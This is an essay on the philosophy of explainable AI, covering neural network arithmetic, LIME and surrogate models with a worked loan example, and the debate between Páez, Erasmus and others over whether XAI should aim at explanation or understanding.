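# Explanation, understanding and truth in explainable AI

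## Opaque models and the methods used to explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making AI models and their outputs understandable to people. It is mainly concerned with opaque models, which are trained models whose workings people, often including their developers, cannot follow. Banks use such models to predict credit risk and hospitals use them to support diagnoses, and people may want to know why a model gave a particular output. Many XAI methods provide a simplified picture of the model that is usually false in some respects. Philosophers have therefore asked what the field should aim at. One answer is explanation, which on the traditional view has to be true. Another is human understanding, which on some accounts can involve some falsehood. Much of the dispute depends on how the models and methods work.

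### What a neural network computes

The standard example of an opaque model is the neural network. It consists of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, arranged in a sequence of layers. The input layer holds the data as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The output layer holds the result, perhaps one number for "dog" and another for "bear". One or more hidden layers lie between them, and a network with several hidden layers is called deep.

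Each neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It takes the numbers held by neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight that fixes how much that connection counts, and adds up the products. It then adds one more number, the bias, which shifts the total up or down, and puts the result through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative totals into zero. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the whole operation as

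aᵢ = ReLU( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ )

where aⱼ is the number held by neuron j in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to i, and bᵢ is the bias of neuron i. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 give 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves alone. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero.

*A short introduction to Neural Networks* (2024) emphasizes that a network is two operations, a linear sum and a non-linear filter, repeated at neuron after neuron. The filter looks simple, but without it the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Every input would then have a fixed effect on the output, which anyone could read off. With the filter, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. In the neuron above,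 raising the second input from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the result by 0.1 when the first input is 0.5, but changes nothing when the first input is 0.2.

A learning algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Donner and colleagues start their beginners' notes with an imaginary network whose hidden neurons have labels such as "fur", "claw" and "four legs", but warn that this is a caricature. Nobody specifies which features a real network should detect. It learns to respond to patterns in the data, which people may or may not be able to describe. Modern systems add a lot to this design, but Donner and colleagues point out that current frontier models still use the same core ideas.

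### Why the weights are not enough

People may not understand a model because a company keeps it secret, or publishes it in a form that means nothing to a loan officer without technical training. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets both obstacles aside to study the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Her opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists were considering deep learning to help decide which particle collisions to record. The sorting procedure keeps about 100 of the 600 million events that occur each second, and some of the physicists wanted to be able to check the reasons for discarding the rest.

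Someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, and so predict how the network will classify a new image. Creel argues that the trace still leaves unclear why the network classified the image as it did, how much each neuron contributed, and why a different network might classify images differently. The trace consists of thousands of multiplications and additions, which are individually intelligible but don't give a reason for the classification. It doesn't provide what she calls functional transparency, which is knowledge of the high-level rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. She distinguishes this from structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency, which is knowledge of what happened on a particular run with particular hardware and data. Someone can have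 any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data on a balloon-borne telescope, and a person who knew only the algorithm and the code would have trouble finding the error.

A program's size is a more serious obstacle to understanding it than its speed. A computer does even simple sums too fast to follow, but people can easily check those afterwards, whereas checking a long enough program by hand would take more than a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose account Creel criticizes, described opaque processes as too fast and too complex for people to follow, and suggested that slowing the computation down until a person could examine each step would in principle make it transparent. But someone who had examined every step might still not see how the steps interact to produce the result. Humphreys's later definition usefully treats opacity as relative,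 so that a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know everything relevant about it. A model can therefore be opaque to its users and clear to its developers, or opaque to both until somebody finds a better way of analysing it.

### A single output and the whole model

A person who asks for an explanation of a model may be asking about one output or about the model as a whole. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why their application failed, while a developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know how it treats applicants in general. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) reports that the field usually treats these as separate goals, using "post-hoc interpretability" for understanding a decision and "transparency" for understanding how the model functions.

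An explanation of one output can be a poor guide to the whole model. Creel observes that if some input makes a program stop at once and print an error message, anyone can trace that path, but the rest of the program may still be impenetrable. It is also contested whether a person can understand one decision without some understanding of the whole model.

### Post-hoc methods

A post-hoc method tries to explain a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. Many such methods need no access to the model's internals, because they feed it inputs, record the outputs, and base the explanation on those.

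The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In their illustration, a model predicts flu from a patient's record, and LIME gives the doctor a short weighted list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. To produce such a list, LIME first describes the case in terms a person can follow, such as which words a document contains or which patches of an image are visible. It then generates many variants by removing some of these components, runs the opaque model on each variant, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. Finally, it fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms. This formula is a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model built to approximate an opaque one. It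 is called a local surrogate because it is meant to be accurate only near one input.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes the following as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the opaque model's output for variant z, g(z) is the surrogate's output for the same variant, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original case. The sum measures how badly the surrogate matches the model near the original case, and the last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity to keep the surrogate short enough to read.

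In one of the paper's examples, a text classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME's list for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The list showed that the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy score.

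Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful weighted sum for LIME to find. LIME also samples the variants at random, so a new sample can give somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

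A saliency map similarly marks the regions of an image that most influenced the output. One way to make a map is to cover parts of the picture in turn and see how the output changes. If the map for a picture of a horse highlights a copyright watermark in the corner, most people will see at once that something has gone wrong. Other maps are harder to interpret. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe one that highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old whom the model has classed as a young adult. The map shows where the relevant information is, but not whether it was the whiteness of the teeth or the smile that mattered.

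Counterfactual methods look for a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the smallest rise in income that would have turned a refusal into an approval. Example-based methods retrieve the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the new one. Páez mentions a proposal to use these methods in clinics, where doctors already justify decisions by citing earlier cases.

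All of these methods start from a single output, whereas a global surrogate approximates the model over its whole range. A common form is the decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to an output. To build one, a developer runs the opaque model on many inputs and trains the tree to reproduce the outputs. The natural measure of a surrogate's success is fidelity, or how closely its outputs match those of the original. Fidelity conflicts with simplicity, and Longo and colleagues list keeping a tree small while preserving high accuracy as an open problem. Some mismatch is to be expected, since there would be no reason to use the opaque model if a simple tree matched it everywhere.

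### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A toy case shows exactly where a surrogate goes wrong. Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant two ratings, x and y, each a whole number from 1 to 6. It multiplies them to get a score and approves the loan if the score is at least 12. The rule is simple, but suppose it is hidden, and people can only submit ratings and read the score and the verdict. An applicant with ratings (3,3) scores 9, and the model refuses the loan.

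To build a linear approximation at that point, start from the score of 9 and ask what one more point of x would add. The answer is 3, because y is 3 and the model multiplies. One more point of y would also add 3. The approximation is therefore

9 + 3(x − 3) + 3(y − 3) = 3x + 3y − 9

and it reaches 12 when 3x + 3y is at least 21, which is to say when x + y is at least 7.

The model approves 17 of the 36 possible applicants. The surrogate approves the same 17 and four more, so it agrees with the model in 32 of 36 cases, a fidelity of about 89% over the whole range. The table lists the four errors alongside the original applicant.

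| Applicant (x, y) | Model's score, x × y | Model's verdict | Surrogate's score, 3x + 3y − 9 | Surrogate's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 9 | refuse | 9 | refuse |
| (1,6) | 6 | refuse | 12 | approve |
| (2,5) | 10 | refuse | 12 | approve |
| (5,2) | 10 | refuse | 12 | approve |
| (6,1) | 6 | refuse | 12 | approve |

These errors all come from the term (x − 3)(y − 3), which is the model's score minus the surrogate's and the part of the multiplication that a sum cannot capture. The surrogate treats the two ratings as independent, so a point of x always adds three to the score. In the model a point of x adds y, which is six for the applicant at (1,6) and one for the applicant at (6,1). The two scores differ little near (3,3). Among the nine applicants whose ratings are each within one point of 3, the surrogate has perfect local fidelity on verdicts, though some of its scores are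 off by one.

LIME would fit a line to weighted samples instead of using calculus, but the difference is harmless in this case. If one fits a line to the scores of all 36 applicants and weights each by closeness to (3,3), using straight-line distance and the exponential weighting in the LIME paper, a point is worth between 3 and 3.5, depending on how sharply the weights fall off. Every such line approves exactly the applicants whose ratings add up to 7 or more.

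A global surrogate could match the model better overall but worse where it matters to this applicant. For example, a tree with two questions, which approves anyone whose x and y are both at least 3, matches the model in 33 of 36 cases, one more than the line. It wrongly refuses (2,6) and (6,2), and wrongly approves the applicant at (3,3). The tree therefore can't explain why the model refused this applicant.

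Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Here the explanandum is the refusal at (3,3). If the bank relies on the linear surrogate, the explanans is that each point of x and each point of y adds three to the score, which leaves this applicant three short. This correctly describes how much one more point on a single rating would raise this applicant's score, but it is false as an account of how the model calculates scores, because the model does no addition.

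The falsehood matters because many philosophers hold that explanation is factive, meaning that it requires truth, as knowledge does. On the traditional condition for scientific explanation, as Páez gives it, both what is explained (the explanandum) and what explains it (the explanans) must be true. As an account of the mechanism, the surrogate fails this condition. Yet science is full of idealizations, which are deliberately false assumptions, and some of them, such as gas molecules without size, do seem to help physicists understand gases. It is disputed whether a surrogate's errors are comparable to these idealizations. The applicant at (3,3) who studies the line learns, correctly, that one more point on either rating would have secured the loan, but gets a wrong picture of how the ratings combine. This leaves open whether something false in this way can give understanding.

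## The argument for making understanding the goal

The linear surrogate for the loan model has failed if XAI aims at explanation in the traditional sense, but it may have succeeded if XAI aims at understanding. Páez argued in 2019 that the field should aim at understanding. His main argument is about truth, and he adds two others about stakeholders and trust.

### The argument from truth

Páez does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

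1. The purpose of an XAI method is to make an opaque model, or one of its outputs, understandable to its stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses or oversees the model or whom it affects.
2. An explanation in the traditional sense must be true.
3. In most cases nobody can give a true explanation of what an opaque model does.
4. Understanding does not require that everything it rests on be true.
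5. A person can come to understand something without having an explanation of it in the traditional sense.
6. Therefore understanding is a better goal for XAI than explanation.

Someone who prefers explanation as the goal could still accept the first premise. Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, who developed two of the best-known theories of scientific explanation, regarded understanding as a psychological by-product. On their view, once philosophers know what a good explanation is, any remaining questions about understanding belong to psychology. Páez, by contrast, thinks researchers can't say what an explanatory method should achieve until they know what it is for a person to understand a model.

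Without the truth requirement, Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy would count as explaining the motions of the planets, and the phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies give off a special substance, would count as explaining fire. Traditional theories disagree about whether an explanation must identify causes, laws of nature, or factors that affect the outcome's probability, but they all assume that investigators can discover these. Páez holds that they generally can't do this for an opaque model, although some philosophers reply that a full description of the weights would be enough. He accepts that people can give a true description of a network's general design and purpose, but this would not explain why the model refused a particular loan.

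Páez relies on philosophers who hold that only the central claims of an understanding must be true, and on others, such as Catherine Elgin, who don't require even those to be true. His argument depends on understanding tolerating more falsehood than explanation does. Otherwise, XAI would gain nothing by changing its goal from explanation to understanding.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a goal must be fully achievable. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez writes that researchers should not insist on a concept that cannot serve their purpose. That is reasonable if explanation is all or nothing. But people often aim at things they can only approach, such as an exact measurement, and a defender of explanation could judge a surrogate by how close it comes to a true account of the model.

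### The arguments from stakeholders and trust

Physics students who go far enough will master the best explanations their field has, but a doctor or parole officer who uses an opaque model has no reason to acquire a computer scientist's expertise. An explanation that satisfies the developer may therefore be useless to them. Páez uses Tim Miller and colleagues' phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to describe researchers who build explanatory models for themselves and not for the intended users. He also complains that the field has ignored how little time users may have. None of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand the result.

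Even a true and simple explanation can leave its audience without understanding. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, imagine a system that uses pictures from traffic cameras to predict congestion at a road junction. Its developers extract the rule, which is that activity in a certain group of pixels makes congestion more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic planner. If they show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, the planner can see why the rule works and when a diversion might make it fail. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the planner knows what the pixels depict but needs to know more about the city's traffic to see why they matter.

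These differences between audiences support a change of goal only if an explanation is a body of information that stays the same whoever receives it. If explaining is something one person does for another, a good explainer already takes the listener's knowledge into account. One of Páez's examples, a subway map, fits either view. The map distorts distances and the position of the tunnels so that passengers can follow it, but it must have the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez regards it as a source of understanding without explanation. Someone else might call it a good explanation of the network for passengers and a bad one for a maintenance crew.

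Páez disputes a common justification for XAI, that people won't trust a model's outputs without an explanation of them. A user might have a model with an excellent record and a clear post-hoc explanation, and still not trust it. Trusting an output means deciding to accept it and act on it, and that decision also depends on the user's goals, resources and willingness to take risks, so two people with the same information may decide differently. People also happily take book recommendations from a system they don't understand, because a bad one does little harm.

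Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital case that supports the same conclusion. Sendak and colleagues built and deployed a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians were not interested in the cause of the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it could support. Sendak and colleagues also found that they could build trust in other ways, such as by involving clinicians in development.

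But none of this favours understanding over explanation. Páez's imagined user already has the best understanding available and may still withhold trust, so understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. The argument works better against judging XAI methods by how much trust they produce.

### Whether understanding needs explanation

The argument from truth fails if people can understand something only through an explanation of it, because then whatever blocks explanation also blocks understanding. Salmon wrote that "understanding results from our ability to fashion scientific explanations". Kareem Khalifa claimed in 2012 that an account of how people know scientific explanations would capture everything philosophically relevant about scientific understanding.

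In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He treats an explanation as a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as an argument from laws of nature to the event being explained. Grasping it takes more than knowing that each proposition is true. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how they do. According to Strevens, this person does not yet understand why Kepler's laws hold.

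Grasping an explanation isn't enough for understanding either if the explanation is incorrect. Young-earth creationists may fully grasp their own account of how a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, and may feel that they understand, but they don't understand how the canyon formed. An applicant who perfectly grasps a false surrogate model could be in the same position, unless the model's apparent falsehoods convey something true, as Strevens thinks the apparent falsehoods in idealized scientific models do.

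Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that understanding can exist without explanation. As Khalifa explains in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Lipton identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, which he took to be knowledge of causes, what is necessary, what is possible, and how different things fit a common pattern. If something else can bring the same benefits, it can bring understanding too.

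One of Lipton's examples is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, the planets sometimes appear to reverse direction, and a person who plays with an orrery may come to see why without being able to put the reason into words. Lipton held that an explanation has to be explicit, so he concluded that this person understands without having an explanation. He took the same view of a scientist who becomes expert at operating a complicated machine and gains causal knowledge that she can't articulate. Páez adds that analogies and examples can also give understanding. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to argue for natural selection, and a logic student learns the rules of deduction from worked examples before she can use them in new situations. Users of XAI can similarly change an input and watch the output, or look at the training cases most similar to their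 own.

Strevens replies that people can grasp explanations they are unable to state. The person with the orrery has an explanation but is the wrong person to communicate it. Khalifa supports the idea of a tacit explanation with three imaginary people. Dan knows that flipping a switch makes a device oscillate, but may have no words for the switch or the device. Emily has the same knowledge and can express it in English. Fred is mute and expresses it in sign language, and he is clearly giving an explanation. If Dan flips the switch to show somebody how the device works, his gesture looks like an improvised version of what Fred does. If a critic insists that explanation requires words, Khalifa argues that Emily then understands more than Dan, because she also knows which sentence describes the cause.

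Khalifa is willing to grant Lipton that there can be understanding without explanation. But he claims that explanation is the ideal for measuring understanding, and that wherever people understand without it, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give them all of that understanding and more. Opaque models would be an exception if Páez is right that true explanations of them are unattainable. Khalifa notes that someone could accept Lipton's framework but reject the stronger claim on the ground that some correct explanations are unknowable.

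Even if Lipton is right about the orrery, the example only makes it plausible that people can understand what they cannot explain in words. Páez also needs to show that a false picture of how the ratings combine can contribute to understanding, and the example does not show this. The benefits on Lipton's list are all kinds of knowledge, and nobody can know what is false. An orrery has the wrong sizes and materials, but what its user learns about the planets' motion is true. An applicant who changes one rating at a time, and learns that one more point would win approval, gains knowledge in much the same way.

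Lipton's story of a boxing match is a closer comparison. Malloy, much the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thought that a spectator who knows only about the fix can understand why Wilson won, although the fix played no part in the knockout. Strevens thinks the spectator just has the wrong explanation. A surrogate that reaches the right verdict by the wrong method resembles the spectator's story but is harder to defend, because the fix would have produced the result if the punch had not, whereas the loan model contains no addition that could have replaced the multiplication.

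### Whether "understanding" is any clearer

XAI researchers apply the word "explanation" to sets of rules, decision trees, typical examples and much else. Páez complains that the word loses any definite meaning if it covers anything that makes a model easier to understand. In his later chapter, he proposes the label "understandable AI". He considers it "largely irrelevant" whether people still call the methods explanations, because they all provide understanding.

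That helps only if "understanding" has a clearer meaning, and philosophers use it in several ways too. Strevens distinguishes understanding that something is true, understanding why it is true, and understanding a theory well enough to explain things with it. A historian can understand the phlogiston theory while knowing that it is false. An applicant might likewise understand the surrogate without understanding the model, and a questionnaire that asked only "Do you understand?" would not distinguish between the two.

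Páez makes the notion more definite by tying understanding to successful use. A person understands a model to the extent that they can use what they know about it, for example to work out what it would do with different inputs, repair it, or game it. Other people can check these abilities, unlike a private feeling of insight. But Páez also holds that the standard of success varies with context. The surrogate, for example, gives understanding by one test of use and not by another. The applicant at (3,3) who relies on it and raises one rating by a point will get the loan, but an applicant at (2,5) who relies on it will expect an approval and receive a refusal.

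*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* sets a stricter standard for understanding in science. It treats the ability to predict as only one criterion and adds the ability to explain, meaning to communicate what one understands.

Specifying the person, the task and the range of cases makes "understanding" reasonably precise. It would also make "explanation" more precise, which weakens the case for abandoning the term "explanation".

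### Two proposals that keep explanation

The philosopher Will Fleisher agreed in 2022 that understanding is the basic notion, and used it to define the field's main terms:

- A model is *interpretable* for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is *transparent* to a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
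- A model is *explainable* to a stakeholder if and only if an XAI method comes with it and supplies an explanation from which the stakeholder can understand why the model reached its decision.

Fleisher treats an explanation as information about causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. Someone who accepts this information and can use it understands why the thing happened. He offers this as a sufficient but not necessary condition for understanding, which leaves room for cases like Lipton's. He disagrees with Páez about truth, because he thinks a simplified and partly false surrogate can still provide an explanation.

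On these definitions, a network may be interpretable for its developer but not for a loan applicant, which seems right. The definitions also make "interpretable" and "transparent" synonyms. That removes a source of confusion, but it leaves no separate words for distinctions such as Creel's between knowing the rule a program follows and knowing how the code implements it. The phrase "to a sufficient degree" does not specify how much understanding is enough, which presumably depends on what the person wants to do.

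Nyrup and Robinson make that dependence part of explanation itself, in a view they call explanatory pragmatism. They regard explaining as an act of communication whose function is to give an audience some relevant understanding, and they connect understanding with the ability to draw inferences. In their definition, how explainable a phenomenon is depends on the explainer, the audience and the conversational context. It is explainable to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that enables them to draw the inferences about it required by the purposes salient in that context.

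The purposes that matter are those of the people discussing whether something is explainable, who may not be the audience. If Mo says he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. If the fridge breaks and he says Jill understands it, he means she could repair it, and he is right if she could, even if she doesn't want to. Similarly, a rejected applicant might be content with any reassuring story, but a regulator who asks whether the model is explainable wants the applicant to be able to challenge the refusal.

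On this account, the linear surrogate for the loan model is a good explanation for the applicant at (3,3) who wants to know whether one more point would be enough. It is a bad explanation for an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats people with one high and one low rating, because it wrongly predicts approval for the applicants at (1,6) and (6,1).

One worry is that almost anything could now count as an explanation. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that information about the stars would be a good explanation if the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. But they answer that this is rarely the only purpose. People usually want the story to be true at least to some extent, and a widely accepted principle of medical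 ethics requires doctors to give patients truthful information. Nyrup and Robinson see the underlying disagreement as an ethical one about which purposes matter, and would rather people argued about that openly than settled it through a definition.

The answer keeps the word "explanation" meaningful, because information that doesn't improve the relevant inferences still fails to explain. But it drops truth as a general requirement, and anyone persuaded by the examples of Ptolemy and phlogiston will think that gives up too much. Whether truth is required should matter less when the purpose is to predict or correct what a model does, since false beliefs about the model then tend to produce wrong inferences. It matters more when someone needs only a narrow range of correct predictions, as the applicant at (3,3) does.

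### What the choice changes in practice

If the goal is understanding, developers have to find out what users can do with a method's output, as well as how the output relates to the model. If only that relation mattered, they could judge their success without involving users, for instance by measuring fidelity. Aiming for understanding also gives developers more remedies. Nyrup and Robinson point out that the best response to a lack of explainability is sometimes to simplify the system or improve the audience's ability to reason about it, rather than supply more information.

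Nyrup and Robinson argue that nobody can assess a claim that a model is interpretable without knowing the audience and the purpose. They make this objection to Song and colleagues, who claimed that their model for predicting whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within twelve months "has good interpretability". The model is a simple linear function of nine features, which describe the patient's clinical history and brain activity in terms that neuroscientists already use. It was right about 88% of the patients in an external test. Doctors had scored eight of the patients who later regained consciousness below the legal threshold at which a family may withdraw life support, and the model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier studies. They treat a physician's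 decision to deploy it and its use in clinical reasoning as separate questions.

Official guidance calls for both understanding and truth. *The Right to Explanation in AI*, published in 2025, finds no firm guidance in the UK's national data strategy on what counts as an appropriate explanation, and looks instead to policy documents, including four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under these principles, an explanation should give the reasoning behind the decision, be understandable to its intended recipient, accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and make clear the limits of the system's design and knowledge. The recipient might make nothing of an accurate printout of a network's weights, yet be satisfied by a clear surrogate model that is inaccurate. A developer who made understanding the goal, as Páez recommends, would therefore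 still have to make sure the explanation was accurate to follow these principles.

In medicine the disagreement extends to whether AI has to be explainable at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, also from 2025, reviews 34 publications from 25 journals over six years and finds no consensus and no trend over time. The ethicist Alex John London, the leading figure on one side, values accuracy above explainability and argues that only this priority fits the goals of evidence-based medicine. Luciano Floridi is the leading figure on the other side, which considers explainability necessary. Counting the positions for and against doesn't show whether the two sides mean the same thing by explainability. The clinicians who used the sepsis tool would be hard to place on either side, because they wanted to know how the developers had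 validated the model but did not want an account of what had caused a patient's sepsis.

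## Whether a true explanation of a neural network is possible

Páez's argument from truth depends on the premise that in most cases nobody can give a true explanation of what an opaque model does. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject this premise. They argue that true explanations of neural networks are already available, and that people who ask for an explanation usually want one they can understand.

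### The thesis that complexity never defeats explanation

Erasmus and his co-authors' central claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to an explanation of something does not make that thing less explainable. They start with Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which people explain an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. Suppose a steel bearing moves across a flat table. One can deduce that it will move from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close. One can also replace this law with several more detailed laws about magnetic force and motion, and add the magnet's distance and the friction of the table. The result is harder to follow, but on this view it is still an explanation of the same kind, because the conclusion follows from true premises,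 however many there are.

Irrelevant premises don't defeat an explanation, though they make it worse. Someone who explains why salt dissolved, and adds that a wizard had hexed it, has still explained it. But the explanation fails if they claim that only hexed salt dissolves, because that is false.

Erasmus and colleagues use as their main example a hospital network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with the experts' category 90% of the time. To explain why it called one image "dense", Erasmus and colleagues would write down the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic, as the output did for the neuron worked out earlier,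 though in far more steps. That neuron had weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.3, so its inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 entailed an output of 0.5.

The thesis can't show that every complicated thing has an explanation, because it only allows a step from an existing explanation to a longer one. For a neural network, the weights have to supply that first explanation. Erasmus and colleagues also reject an easier way to argue that networks are explainable. Some philosophers hold that an explanation is the set of causes in the world, whether or not anybody has described them. On that view every network would be explainable simply because it exists, but this wouldn't help people who want an explanation in the sense of a text that somebody can give.

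In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez answers that the thesis is trivial if explanations are causes in the world and false if they are true descriptions. His opponents take explanations to be descriptions, so his case against them depends on three main reasons for calling the thesis false: a list of weights is not a law, nobody can tell which model produced the output, and the computation is not a causal process.

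### Whether a list of weights is a law

Hempel held that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law. Páez thinks a description of a trained model is such a list (this weight is 2, that one is −1, and so on). He finds nothing general in the model, which is a custom-made device whose parameters reflect one set of training data.

But the weights also define a rule that is general in one sense. "For any inputs a and b, this neuron outputs ReLU(2a − b + 0.3)" covers inputs that nobody has tried, and no finite list of cases is equivalent to it. Páez himself, arguing for a different point earlier in the same chapter, describes machine-learning models as "akin to a law of nature" because they admit infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The remaining objection is that the rule concerns one particular artefact, whereas Hempel wanted laws that mention no particular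 things. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also doubt that a network instantiates a law.

This probably does show that the weights fail Hempel's test, but it is less clear that the failure matters, since Páez notes that philosophers now regard Hempel's models as "museum pieces". One reason is that deduction works in both directions. As Schuster and Boge recall, the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun entail the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length and the angle also entail the height, which they don't explain. The same problem arises for the neuron, whose weights, bias, second input of 0.8 and output of 0.5 together entail that the first input was 0.5. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the output does not explain the input. To count as an explanation, a derivation from the weights must therefore include some account of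 what depends on what.

Yunus Prasetya raised another objection, based on Philip Kitcher's view that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A list of one network's weights may yield only that network's outputs, so it unifies very little. *Interpretability and Unification* (Erasmus and Brunet 2022) grants this but replies that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". It adds that AI research does have unifying patterns, such as gradient descent (a common training procedure) and the architecture of the mammogram network, which other developers use for all sorts of images. Those patterns may help to explain how networks in general come to classify images well, but they don't explain why this network classified this mammogram as dense.

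### Chance and the identity of the model

In 2019 Páez gave a different reason why true explanations are out of reach: many opaque models, including deep neural networks, are stochastic. Developers introduce randomness when they select data, train the model and evaluate it. But this randomness is in how the model came about. If someone rolled dice to choose the weights of the neuron above and got 2 and −1, the same inputs would still give the same output every time. Páez agrees in the later chapter, writing that the trained model "does not behave stochastically".

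Some systems add randomness after training. A chatbot often picks its next word at random, favoring more probable words. The weights and the text so far still determine the probabilities, and the developer can record each random choice.

The later chapter also points out that no class of inputs leads to the correct decision every time. That is true, but the explanation has to account for the output, and a wrong output follows from the weights just as strictly as a right one.

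Páez also raises a more technical objection, based on identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually fail this test. For example, swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, rearranges the parameters but leaves the network's function unchanged, so both versions fit any data equally well. Páez infers that nobody can verify which of many equivalent models generated an output, and that the true description of the model is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

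The inference confuses which parameters a network should have, which training data may not determine, with which parameters it does have. Anyone who holds the trained model can find out the latter by printing every weight. They can also run an image through the model, record what each neuron did and repeat the run as a check.

The objection does apply to people who can only submit inputs and read outputs. A rejected applicant can't work out how the bank's model is built from the scores alone, and neither can a regulator without access to the model. But this is because the bank keeps the model secret, which it could change by giving them the model file.

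Páez also objects, like Creel, that even with full access to the weights, it is unclear how the inputs lead to the output. Erasmus and colleagues can agree, since they hold that complexity makes a network harder to understand but does not prevent it from being explained.

### Causes inside a computation

Wesley Salmon's later theory requires an explanation to show how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. In this theory, causal processes are physical things that can carry a mark from place to place, as a moving ball carries a scratch. Erasmus and colleagues treat the signals that pass between a network's neurons as causal interactions in this sense. They also describe the network as a mechanism, a set of parts whose activities regularly produce the output, in the way biologists describe how ribosomes assemble a protein.

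Páez considers this only an analogy, because artificial neurons pass numbers to each other and numbers don't collide. He accepts that a computer's circuits are physical, but denies that anyone could match their states with the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm may use different physical parts of the machine.

Like multiplication, the abstract function that a network computes has no causes, but a run on an actual machine does. Engineers design hardware and software so that certain physical states stand for certain numbers, and nobody could build a working computer without being able to match the two. Different runs use different parts of the memory, but that doesn't seem to rule out a true causal explanation. A programmer can truly say that a program crashed because it divided by zero without knowing which transistors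 were involved.

James Woodward's interventionist theory allows for causes of this kind. Roughly, one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second while other influences on the second stay fixed. On this theory, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if something else had been different. If the neuron's second input stays at 0.8 and the first is lowered from 0.5 to 0.2, the output falls from 0.5 to zero. Overwriting the output with zero leaves the inputs unchanged, so the output depends on the inputs and not the reverse, a direction missing from the bare deduction.

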